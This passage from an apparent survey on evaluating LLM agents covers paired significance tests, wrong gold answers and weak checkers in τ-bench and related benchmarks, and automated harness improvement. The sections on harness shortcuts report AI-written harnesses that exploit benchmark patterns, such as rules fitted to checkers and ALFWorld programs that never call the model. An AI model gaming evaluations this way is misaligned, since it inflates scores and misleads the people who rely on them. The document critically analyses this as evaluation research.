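Readers also need to check how a published interval is defined. In April 2025, Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard used "confidence interval" to mean the range from the lowest to the highest score across an agent's runs. The top seven agents at the time had one run each, so they had no interval.

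### Paired comparisons

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Some tasks are hard for both agents, and taking the difference between their results on each task cancels out that shared difficulty.

Suppose one agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and another solves 70 of the same tasks. If the results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from −2 to 22. If the first agent solved 14 tasks that the second failed, and the second solved 4 that the first failed, the paired interval is 2 to 18 points. McNemar's test gives (14 − 4)²/18 = 5.6, which also indicates a significant difference. This test can't be run from the published success rates alone, so a benchmark should release the result for each task.

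McNemar's test requires a single pass or fail result per task, so repeated runs must be combined. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a task as solved only if every run succeeded, which ignores an improvement from one success in three runs to two. They therefore also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task. The test drops tasks with no change, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and adds up the ranks of the improvements.

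For example, if the numbers of successes on five tasks change by +1, +1, −1, +2 and +3, the three smallest changes share rank 2, and the other two have ranks 4 and 5. The ranks of the improvements add up to 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 13 out of 15, compared with an expected 7.5 if the change had no effect. Five tasks are too few for significance, but the same calculation works for hundreds.

The two tests gave different results for the effect of clearer instructions on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model. Its average number of successes per task rose by 0.14, which was statistically significant, but the net gain of 9 tasks solved in all three runs was not. Kimi succeeded more often with clearer instructions, but it did not become reliable on many more tasks.

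Neither test can separate the leaders in Kryukov and Petrov's Rails results. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both passed 58 runs and Claude Fable 5 passed 57, so a different result in one run could have changed the ranking. Testing every pair among their 17 models would take 136 comparisons. Even if all the models were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce about seven "significant" differences, so evaluators should choose in advance which agents to compare or use a stricter threshold.

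## Errors and ambiguities in the benchmarks

Repeating a task does not help if the benchmark marks a correct run as wrong, because the same error will recur every time. Four kinds of fault can distort a result, and each needs a different fix.

| Fault | Example | Consequence | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong gold answer | An airline checker requires a total of $1,628, but the correct total is $708 | A correct run fails | Correct the answer |
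| Policy with several readings | The policy does not settle whether an agent may change flights after upgrading a basic economy ticket | A defensible run fails | Clarify the policy or accept several outcomes |
| Checker that tests the wrong thing | A task allows one hour between requests, but the checker allows 24 | A wrong run passes | Correct the checker |
| Checker that an idle agent passes | The correct outcome is an unchanged database | A run without any work passes | Also check what the agent looked up or said |

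### Wrong gold answers

In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to cancel two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, for a total of $708. An agent gave this answer, made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the expected state. It still failed because the checker searched its messages for "1628". *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found that the $1,628 total includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of τ²-bench, also corrected the total to $708.

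The new total may not fully repair this task. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports that the task's gold actions also cancel reservations that meet none of the airline's four conditions for cancellation.

Yano and colleagues repaired six airline and 12 retail tasks. One gold answer included a 7.5-hour flight although the customer had set a three-hour limit. In other tasks, the instructions did not specify a payment method, so an agent could match the gold answer only by luck. To find such errors, the researchers ran every task three times with the model GLM-5.2 and examined those it failed at least twice. This method can miss a wrong gold answer if the model makes the same mistake.

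A program that generates gold answers can repeat one error across many tasks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that require applying written rules to cases. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, a negative result on one line of the tax form should be entered as zero, but the reference program kept the negative number. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 gold answers.

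### Auditing a policy for loopholes

Sometimes the gold answer is only one of several that the policy allows. Cao calls this kind of gap in the policy a loophole, and ran a two-stage audit to look for loopholes in the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench.

In the first stage, Cao used only the policy text and asked whether each clause covers the situation, whether it covers edge cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on something the policy never defines. In the second stage, Cao examined tasks with at least one failed run. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on a clause, the clause was ambiguous or silent, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision.

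The first stage found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. The second stage confirmed five of them, which affect seven of the 50 airline tasks and no retail tasks. Most of the others have not affected a result because no current task involves them. One concerns the rule that the airline may cancel business-class bookings. The policy does not specify whether the customer must have booked business class originally or can upgrade later. The *GRADUS* example, in which an upgrade makes an economy booking cancellable, assumes that a later upgrade counts.

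Three models attempted every task four times. The table shows their success rates on airline tasks, in percent.

| Model | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 tasks | All 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 32.1 | 64.5 | 60.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7 | 40.7 | 40.0 |
| Average | 37 | 51 | 49 |

The models were also less consistent on the affected tasks. The variance between runs of the same task, which can be at most 0.25, averaged 0.110 on these tasks and 0.068 on the others.

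Cao argues that if the affected tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's success rate should have fallen the least on them, but GPT-5, the strongest, fell the most. However, comparing the affected tasks with the other 43 exaggerates the effect of ambiguity, because only tasks with at least one failure could count as affected, and any task that every model solved every time is among the 43. This selection lowers the affected tasks' average success rate and probably raises their variance. Some failures also had nothing to do with the policy. On one compensation task, all four Kimi runs ended because of tool errors or missing data before the agent reached the decision.

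Individual runs are better evidence. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In task 27, GPT-5 once took this to mean that it had to change the reservation first. It changed the flights and then issued a certificate for $150, the amount in the gold answer. The run failed because the gold answer left the flights unchanged. All 12 runs on this task failed.

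### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

The airline's policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows a cabin change "without changing the flights". In task 32, a customer called Ivan Rossi has a basic economy ticket from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. The gold answer has two steps:

1. The agent upgrades the reservation to economy and keeps the original flights, as the cabin rule allows.
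2. The agent changes the flights of what is now an economy reservation, as the rules for economy allow.

Neither call breaks a rule on its own, but the policy does not specify whether the restriction depends on the ticket the customer originally bought or on its current cabin class. GPT-5 and Mistral treated the upgrade as the way to allow the change, while Kimi still applied the restriction.

In task 45, another basic economy customer wants a refund, a different flight date and insurance. Here the gold answer is to refuse all three requests. GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the upgrade route in one run and failed.

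| | Task 32 | Task 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold answer in τ²-bench | upgrade, then change the flights | refuse |
| Successful runs | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Instruction that τ³-bench added for the customer | ask for the upgrade, then the flight change | refuse any upgrade |
| Outcome required by τ³-bench | change the flights | leave the reservation unchanged |

Sierra fixed these opposite answers without changing either policy. The two answers are compatible if the agent may use the upgrade route only when the customer asks for it. Cao regards them as contradictory and proposes adding a sentence to the policy that would impose almost the same condition. Without that sentence, an agent that reads the restriction strictly still fails task 32, and the same dispute can arise whenever somebody writes a new task.

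τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao found. If the two selections were independent, the chance of this would be 1.6%. However, frequent failures probably drew both Sierra's and Cao's attention to the same tasks, so the overlap is weaker confirmation than that figure suggests.

### Why retail had no affected tasks

The two loopholes in the retail policy never affected a result because the tools allowed only one course of action. For example, the policy lets an agent call the tool for modifying an order only once, but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. Once an order is modified, its status is no longer "pending", and the tools reject further changes. Airline reservations, however, keep their status after a change, so an agent can upgrade a reservation and then modify it, or cancel it and rebook.

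Cao counted 32 checks of this kind in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools. The airline policy is also more complicated, with 24 conditional clauses compared with 13 in the retail policy. Either difference could explain why only airline tasks were affected, and comparing the two domains can't show which one does because they differ in both respects. An experiment could test the explanations separately by adding checks to the airline tools without changing the policy, or by simplifying the policy without changing the tools.

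The result for retail also depends on the auditor's judgement. Yano and colleagues changed three retail tasks that expected the agent to refuse an exchange for an identical item, because they found no rule against such exchanges in the policy. Cao considered the same question and did not count it as a genuine ambiguity.

### Checkers that test the wrong thing

A checker can have the right gold answer and still not test what the task requires. In WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks, one task requires the agent to schedule requests no more than an hour apart. Xiao and Cai submitted a schedule with a two-hour gap, and the checker accepted it because the checker's limit was 24 hours. In TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, an agent must tell managers what their equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. The checker looked only for the totals, so it gave full marks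 to replies with the budget decisions reversed.

A mismatch between a task's instructions and its tests can make the task nearly impossible. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different database system. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected this in version 2.1, along with faults in 27 other tasks. After these corrections, every task had at least one successful run.

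*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes checkers automatically and a method for testing existing ones. The method removes one step from the gold solution or slightly changes one argument, producing a near-miss that the checker should reject. It also tests the checker on the gold solution with a harmless read call added, which it should accept, and on a run that does nothing.

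The checkers passed all these tests on 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks from the τ-bench family. On another 33, they rejected the idle run but accepted at least one near-miss, and caught only 53% of near-misses on average. This method relies on the gold solution being correct, so it would not have detected the mistaken $1,628.

Reading whole runs can reveal both kinds of error. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, three experts reviewed 496 runs on four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the verdicts (18.5%). They disagreed with 11 of the verdicts on the 112 τ²-bench runs, and eight of those 11 were successes marked as failures. Vaghasiya and colleagues label the 112 runs as retail, but the runs include the flight task with the wrong total.

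The highest rate of disagreement, 30.5%, was on LiveMCPBench, where a language model writes new criteria for each run and then judges the run by them. Over 23 repetitions, one agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from the agent, but replacing a fixed checker with a model does not guarantee better verdicts.

### What an idle agent scores

In the remaining 24 tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, all from the airline domain, the gold solution changes nothing in the database. Usually the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the agent should refuse. In 23 of these tasks, the checker also doesn't require the agent's messages to include any information, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

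Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in the original τ-bench. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. They call this a failure of task validity, because an agent can pass without the ability the task is meant to measure.

An agent can also pass a task by giving up on it. In one retail run that Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed, a customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without processing the returns, and the checker accepted the unchanged database.

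Correcting a gold answer can make this problem worse. In tasks 2 and 27, the only database change in the original gold answer was a compensation certificate. τ³-bench removed the certificate because the customer does not want to change or cancel the booking. As a result, an idle agent now leaves the database in the correct state. Benchmark developers can mitigate the problem by publishing an idle agent's score, or by also checking that each tested agent looked up the facts needed for a refusal.

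### Empty responses left out of the average

τ-bench treated empty responses in yet another way when it calculated its averages. Yano and colleagues found that the benchmark's software classifies empty responses and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors. It retries the run up to three times and, if the error persists, leaves the run out of the average.

Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks with this procedure, the highest of 11 models. When Yano and colleagues counted these errors as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, the lowest. It had returned an empty response in 75 of its 150 runs. Excluding those runs would raise the score only to about 57%, so malformed calls and retries probably account for the rest of the drop. Its retail score fell from 85.3% to 50.9% and its telecom score from 98.7% to 52.0%. Scores for the strongest models changed little.

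This casts doubt on the same model's surprisingly good customer-service scores in Xu and colleagues' comparison. If they used the benchmark's standard averaging method, much of that apparent ability may come from runs that the software discarded.

### Leaked test examples

A benchmark is contaminated if an agent, or the model inside it, has already seen the test tasks or their answers. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed all results for one τ-bench agent from its airline leaderboard. The agent's harness gave the model worked examples, and the file of examples included tasks from the test set.

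In such a case, the test tasks may be sound, and the scores of other agents remain valid. A wrong gold answer can also help reveal contamination. An agent that reports $1,628 for the flights has either made the same mistake as the task's author or seen the answer.

### How corrections change scores and rankings

The table compares scores before and after some of these corrections. Xiao and Cai rescored the same model responses each time, so the differences in their scores come entirely from the correction.

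| Correction | Before | After | Effect on ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Princeton HAL excludes 24 of 50 airline tasks | best agent 58.8% | best agent 83.1% | not clear |
| Cao removes seven airline tasks | GPT-5 60.0% | GPT-5 64.5% | lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points |
| Yano and colleagues count empty and malformed responses | Qwen3.5-4B 93.3% | 28.7% | first to last of 11 |
| Xiao and Cai correct the tax answers | 195 to 241 of 300 accepted | 220 to 261 | order unchanged |
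| Xiao and Cai correct how a tax checker reads numbers | 8 or 9 of 96 accepted | 87 to 91 | GPT6 Luna falls from first to last of three |
| Xiao and Cai count missing answers in ConditionalQA | Gemma 4 31B 58.0% | 47.2% | second to last of three |

The checker in the fifth row deleted decimal points, so it read the answer $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and rejected it. In the last row, the software for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, left unanswered questions out of the score. τ-bench's averages have much the same fault.

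Princeton HAL excluded tasks with wrong answers, gold actions that contradict the policy, unclear instructions, or dates that make the request impossible. The 13 listed agents averaged 44.4% on all 50 tasks and 62.0% on the remaining 26. If both averages cover the same agents, those agents averaged about 25% on the excluded tasks. Removing the faulty tasks also widened the gap between the best and worst agents from 37.5 to 51 points.

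Yano and colleagues' repairs had a similar effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 27.8% of its runs on the six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired Japanese versions. The change of language cannot easily explain the improvement, because the model scored about ten points lower in Japanese on the airline tasks that were not repaired. But several weaker models did worse on the repaired tasks, so removing a fault raises an agent's score only if the agent can solve the corrected task.

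### When the policy really is ambiguous

One objection to removing ambiguities is that real company policies contain them too. An employee who is unsure what a rule means should ask a supervisor, and a benchmark without unclear rules cannot test whether an agent would do the same.

τ-bench does not test this well either, because the agent can only ask the customer or transfer the conversation to a human. The customer can say which card to charge but has no authority to interpret the airline's policy. A transfer changes nothing in the database, so it produces the state required in task 45 but not the one required in task 32, although both involve the same unclear rule. The policy on transfers is ambiguous as well. It tells the agent to transfer requests it cannot handle, but not whether that includes requests the policy forbids.

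Cao recommends accepting several outcomes where a policy is truly unclear. This is fairer than requiring one of them, but an agent that never noticed the ambiguity would also pass. To score the decision to ask, a benchmark has to specify:

- which questions the policy leaves open, so that the checker can distinguish necessary questions from needless ones;
- whom the agent can ask, and what that person will answer;
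- what the agent must look up before asking, so that it cannot pass by escalating every request at once;
- which final states are correct after each answer, and whether a transfer is enough if no answer is available.

Ivan Rossi's request could become three such tasks. In the first, the agent looks up the reservation and asks a supervisor whether an upgraded ticket can change flights. The supervisor says yes, and the agent makes both changes. In the second, the supervisor says no, and the agent must leave the reservation unchanged. In the third, the answer is in the policy, so an agent that asks a supervisor has escalated needlessly.

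## Changing the harness or changing the model

Engineers can reduce an agent's failures by training the model on runs from the environment, which changes its weights, or by keeping the weights fixed and changing the harness. A new harness can give the agent different instructions, block some of its actions and redirect a stalled run. Several models can share one harness, but engineers have to repeat the training for each new model.

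If changing the harness makes a weak model do well, the model's reasoning may have been good enough all along. Xu and colleagues argue that this is the case for many failures in deterministic environments, citing as evidence Life-Harness, the improved harness they developed.

### How Life-Harness works

Life-Harness has four layers, which act at different points in a run. In the ALFWorld task of cleaning a spatula and putting it on the table, they work as follows:

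1. The contract layer acts before the run. It adds rules and common pitfalls to the tool descriptions, here the order of the steps: find the object, take it, clean it, deliver it.
2. The skill layer searches a library of advice from training runs and adds the entry whose wording best matches the task, such as to pick up an object before cleaning it.
3. The action layer checks each command against the list of admissible actions. It corrects near matches and blocks repeated invalid commands. In the airline domain, it also acts as a gate on cancellations and other write calls.
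4. The trajectory layer reads each response and keeps track of visited places and the current step. It detects loops and suggests a next command. Close to the step limit, it can put the object down for the agent if that would complete the task.

GPT-5.5 writes the layers, using training runs by a much weaker agent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In each round, the agent attempts up to 50 training tasks, and GPT-5.5 looks for recurring failures and edits the harness. A program then replays recorded runs to check that the new version works, and GPT-5.5 has three attempts to repair any defects. Finally, the agent attempts the same tasks with the new version, which replaces the old one only if the agent solves more of them. One more solved task is enough, so a useless edit can pass because of a lucky run. After six rounds, Xu and colleagues freeze the harness and test it on other tasks from the same environment.

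### Results and two rival methods

Xu and colleagues compared Life-Harness with two other methods that have a language model improve a harness over several rounds. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent the code, scores and full run records of all earlier versions and lets it rewrite the harness freely. *Agentic Harness Engineering*, or AHE (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), splits the harness into seven kinds of component, such as tools, memory and the system prompt. The editing model must predict which tasks each edit will fix and which it may break, and the next round tests the prediction.

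The table shows the percentage of test tasks that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved with each harness.

| Environment | Test tasks | Original | Meta-Harness | AHE | Life-Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 109 | 16.5 | 35.8 | 89.0 | 88.1 |
| WebShop | 200 | 29.5 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| Operating system | 144 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 37.5 | 39.6 |
| Database | 300 | 44.0 | 50.3 | 57.3 | 65.0 |
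| Airline | 20 | 35.0 | 11.7 | 35.0 | 60.0 |
| Retail | 40 | 48.0 | 33.3 | 45.8 | 63.0 |
| Telecom | 40 | 25.8 | 50.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 |

Life-Harness raised the average from 27.9% to 59.5% on the four AgentBench environments and from 36.3% to 71.0% on the three customer-service domains. AHE did better than Life-Harness on telecom and, by a single task, on ALFWorld, but it used about three times as many tokens to develop its harnesses.

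Meta-Harness did much worse, but this may be due to the set-up. Xu and colleagues gave every method six rounds with GPT-5.5 as the editor, while Lee and colleagues typically try about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness on ALFWorld with Claude Opus 4.8 as the editor. All five of their agents, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters, ended up solving every training task.

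Xu and colleagues then reused the Life-Harness versions developed with Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 17 other open-weight models, and added AppWorld as an eighth environment. Success rose in 132 of the 144 model-environment pairs, stayed the same in four and fell in eight. Seven of the eight declines involved the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models. On the seven environments in the table, the average gain was 2.8 points for GPT 5.5, 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

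No other group appears to have published a replication of Life-Harness. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the AHE experiment on Terminal-Bench in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, but switched off the part of AHE that looks up existing harnesses and advice. In the original experiment, Lin, Liu and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, but they developed and scored the harness on the same 89 tasks. Wang and colleagues kept 34 tasks aside for the test, and the average success rate on these across three models was 63.2% both before and after the harness was evolved.

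Life-Harness passes this particular test, because its training and test tasks are different.

### Removing one layer at a time

Xu and colleagues report the drop in performance from removing each layer as a percentage of the full harness's score. A 61.7% drop on the airline tasks means the success rate fell from 60% to 23%. The table converts all the drops into approximate success rates for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

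| Environment | Original harness | No contract layer | No skill layer | No action layer | No trajectory layer | All four layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 16.5 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 12 | 88.1 |
| WebShop | 29.5 | 44 | 45 | 43 | 34 | 45.5 |
| Operating system | 21.5 | 34 | 34 | 16 | 34 | 39.6 |
| Database | 44.0 | 54 | 63 | 62 | 62 | 65.0 |
| Airline | 35.0 | 55 | 55 | 23 | 58 | 60.0 |
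| Retail | 48.0 | 52 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 63.0 |
| Telecom | 25.8 | 76 | 74 | 81 | 57 | 90.0 |

In three environments, the agent did worse with three layers than with the original harness. On ALFWorld, for example, it solved 12% of the tasks with every layer except the trajectory layer, and 16.5% with no added layers. The layers evidently depend on one another, perhaps because the instructions in one lead to behaviour that another has to correct. The drop from removing a layer therefore doesn't measure that layer's separate contribution.

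AHE's components also interact. Lin, Liu and colleagues added them to the original harness one at a time. Memory raised success by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3 and middleware (code that runs around the model's calls) by 2.2. These gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 points gained with the whole harness. The new system prompt alone lowered success by 2.3 points.

### Training the model

xLAM-2-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that its developers trained to use tools, in scenarios related to τ-bench. Xu and colleagues tested both models with and without Life-Harness. The table gives average success rates in percent.

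| Model and harness | Airline and retail | Telecom | AgentBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 43.3 | 45.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Life-Harness | 57.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 |
| xLAM-2-32B, original | 50.4 | 39.2 | 23.1 |
| xLAM-2-32B, Life-Harness | 70.4 | 45.8 | 52.0 |

On airline and retail tasks, the harness helped more than the training, and the two together worked best. The harness had an advantage in this comparison, however, because GPT-5.5 developed it on tasks from the same benchmark. On other tasks, the trained model did worse than the original model. Its success rate was 37.6% on ALFWorld, down from 70.6%, and 5.3% on the database tasks, down from 55.3%. With Life-Harness, the trained model solved 91.7% of the ALFWorld tasks, almost as many as the original model with the same harness.

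Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied this side effect systematically for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeds. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five. Training on ALFWorld raised the larger model's score there from 26.6% to 92.0%. Life-Harness raised the same model's ALFWorld score from 12.8% to 81.7%, but with different test tasks and a higher step limit.

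In environments where the models had not trained, the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. The gain depended on how similar the environments were. Training on question answering with a search engine raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, but training in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to rely on this list, which WebShop does not supply in the same way.

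One model can still learn several environments. When Xi and colleagues trained their WebShop model further on a crafting game, it did slightly better at the game than a model trained only on the game, and its WebShop score barely changed (86.5 before, 86.3 after). Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them.

The two routes can be combined. *Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to edit the harness of another model. The table shows success rates with Qwen3.5-9B as the agent.

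| Set-up | ALFWorld | WebShop | Database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default harness | 40.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 |
| Edited harness | 53.2 | 42.2 | 65.3 |
| Edited harness, and agent trained on the tasks | 84.0 | 43.0 | 65.7 |

Training the agent after its harness had been edited added 31 points on ALFWorld but less than one point in each of the other environments. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model to edit its own harness, so a stronger model isn't needed to edit it.

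### How much of the gain is added knowledge

Much of Life-Harness's content is knowledge about the tasks, although Xu and colleagues describe it as a repair of the interface between model and environment. Some of this knowledge, such as the four conditions for cancelling a flight, only repeats the written policy. Other parts do work the model would otherwise have to do. In the airline domain, for instance, the harness calculates refunds and free baggage allowances and adds them to the tools' responses.

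A few rules seem to fit the benchmark more than the job. The telecom harness has a special way of talking to the benchmark's difficult simulated customers. The database harness changes an empty result to 0 when the checker requires 0. The WebShop advice includes a note that a price about 5% over budget can be acceptable, although the scoring formula gives no credit for a price above the limit.

Ding and colleagues developed a way to measure how much of a gain comes from such content. Let *S* be the success rate on the tasks used for development, *H₀* the original harness and *H* the improved one. They build two further versions. *H₀⁺* is the original harness with as much computation as the improved one uses, for example by taking a majority vote over ten attempts. *H⁻* is the improved harness without the shortcuts that they found in it. The gain then splits into three parts:

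$$S(H) - S(H_0) = \underbrace{S(H_0^{+}) - S(H_0)}_{\text{more computation}} + \underbrace{S(H) - S(H^{-})}_{\text{shortcuts}} + \underbrace{S(H^{-}) - S(H_0^{+})}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

A shortcut is anything that exploits a pattern in the benchmark instead of making the agent better at the task. Ding and colleagues examined 21 significant gains from Meta-Harness, AHE and a third method. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The shares varied widely, and on repairs to real software, the part explained by neither was usually the largest.

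The extreme case was ALFWorld, where Meta-Harness produced programs for the two smallest agents that never called the language model. One program contained a table of where 47 objects are usually found and fixed recipes, such as using the microwave for heating. The programs also did well on new games, including task types that Ding and colleagues had left out of the development set. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the programs, had probably learned about ALFWorld in training, so testing on new tasks does not reveal this kind of shortcut.

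Ding and colleagues did not examine Life-Harness, but its ALFWorld version contains similar recipes and can suggest the agent's next command. It still needs a capable model, since Llama-xLAM-2-8B solved only 11.9% of the tasks with it. Whether the recipes count as overfitting depends on their purpose. The microwave heats food in every ALFWorld kitchen, so someone who needs an agent only for ALFWorld can rely on the recipe. But if an agent succeeds after the harness supplies the recipe, it may have failed earlier because it didn't know what to do, rather than because the interface was at fault.

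Xu and colleagues argue against this reading mainly by comparing Life-Harness with methods that improve only the prompt. Life-Harness did better in all seven environments, so checking actions and redirecting runs must add something that instructions alone do not. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of the interface from the effect of knowledge, because the code that redirects a run also contains knowledge of the task.

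### Smaller gains for stronger models

Across the seven environments, Life-Harness raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average by 33 points and GPT 5.5's by 2.8. GPT 5.5 gained less partly because it had fewer failures to fix. But the harness removed about 48% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's failures and only 12% of GPT 5.5's, so having fewer failures doesn't fully explain GPT 5.5's smaller gain.

GPT-5.5 wrote the harness, so this is expected if the harness mainly passed on knowledge that GPT-5.5 already had. In that case, the gains GPT-5.5 still made are the best evidence that the interface itself was at fault. It gained nothing on the retail tasks and most on the database tasks (7.3 points) and operating-system tasks (5.7 points), where even a strong model may have to guess the required answer format.

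AHE shows a similar pattern. Lin, Liu and colleagues developed their harness with GPT-5.4, then used it unchanged with other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 10.1 points, while GPT-5.4 at two other levels of reasoning effort gained 2.3. The researchers suggest that a stronger model works out for itself what the harness would have supplied.

AppWorld is an exception. There, Life-Harness raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 54.4% to 73.7%, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct only from 1.8% to 5.3%. A model that can barely operate the apps may be unable to use the help. In customer service, the harness also affects how well strong models perform. *A²E* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in nine general-purpose harnesses, and the model's success rate varied considerably on τ-bench and τ³-bench.

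### Twenty airline tasks

The airline test set has only 20 tasks, so each task is worth 5 points. Xu and colleagues ran each task three times, so each run is worth about 1.7 points. GPT 5.5's gain on these tasks, from 78.3% to 80.0%, is a difference of one successful run.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 25-point gain means 15 more successful runs out of 60. If the two sets of results are independent, the gain has a standard error of between 9 and 15 points, depending on how strongly failures concentrate on particular tasks. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Success on the airline tasks also rose for 16 of the 18 open-weight models, which makes a chance result less likely. But all 18 attempted the same 20 tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether success would also rise on other tasks.

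Some runs also seem to be missing from the averages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.8% with the harness, which matches 48 successes in 58 runs but no whole number of successes in 60. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores match 54 runs. This is consistent with Yano and colleagues' finding that τ-bench's software discards some failed runs.

### One harness for each environment

Xu and colleagues state that each version of Life-Harness serves one environment. An airline that also wants an agent for its internal databases needs a second harness, with its own training tasks and a checker to score them.

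Other researchers have tested how well an improved harness works on other tasks or with other models. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 improved a harness on three tasks about making computer systems faster. The new harness also helped on other tasks of this kind and with another model, but brought no clear gain on unrelated tasks. In *Raven* (2026), improved harnesses for Qwen3.6-27B raised success on new tasks within each of the seven benchmarks tested, including AppWorld. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tries to develop one harness for many domains by drawing every training batch from five benchmarks, so that each edit has to work for all of them.

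In some environments, a harness can adapt during the task. Wang and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools while playing, under the same 2,000-action limit. For example, it wrote tools that compare successive screens. This works because the games return detailed feedback and a mistake wastes only a few moves, neither of which is true of a live booking system.
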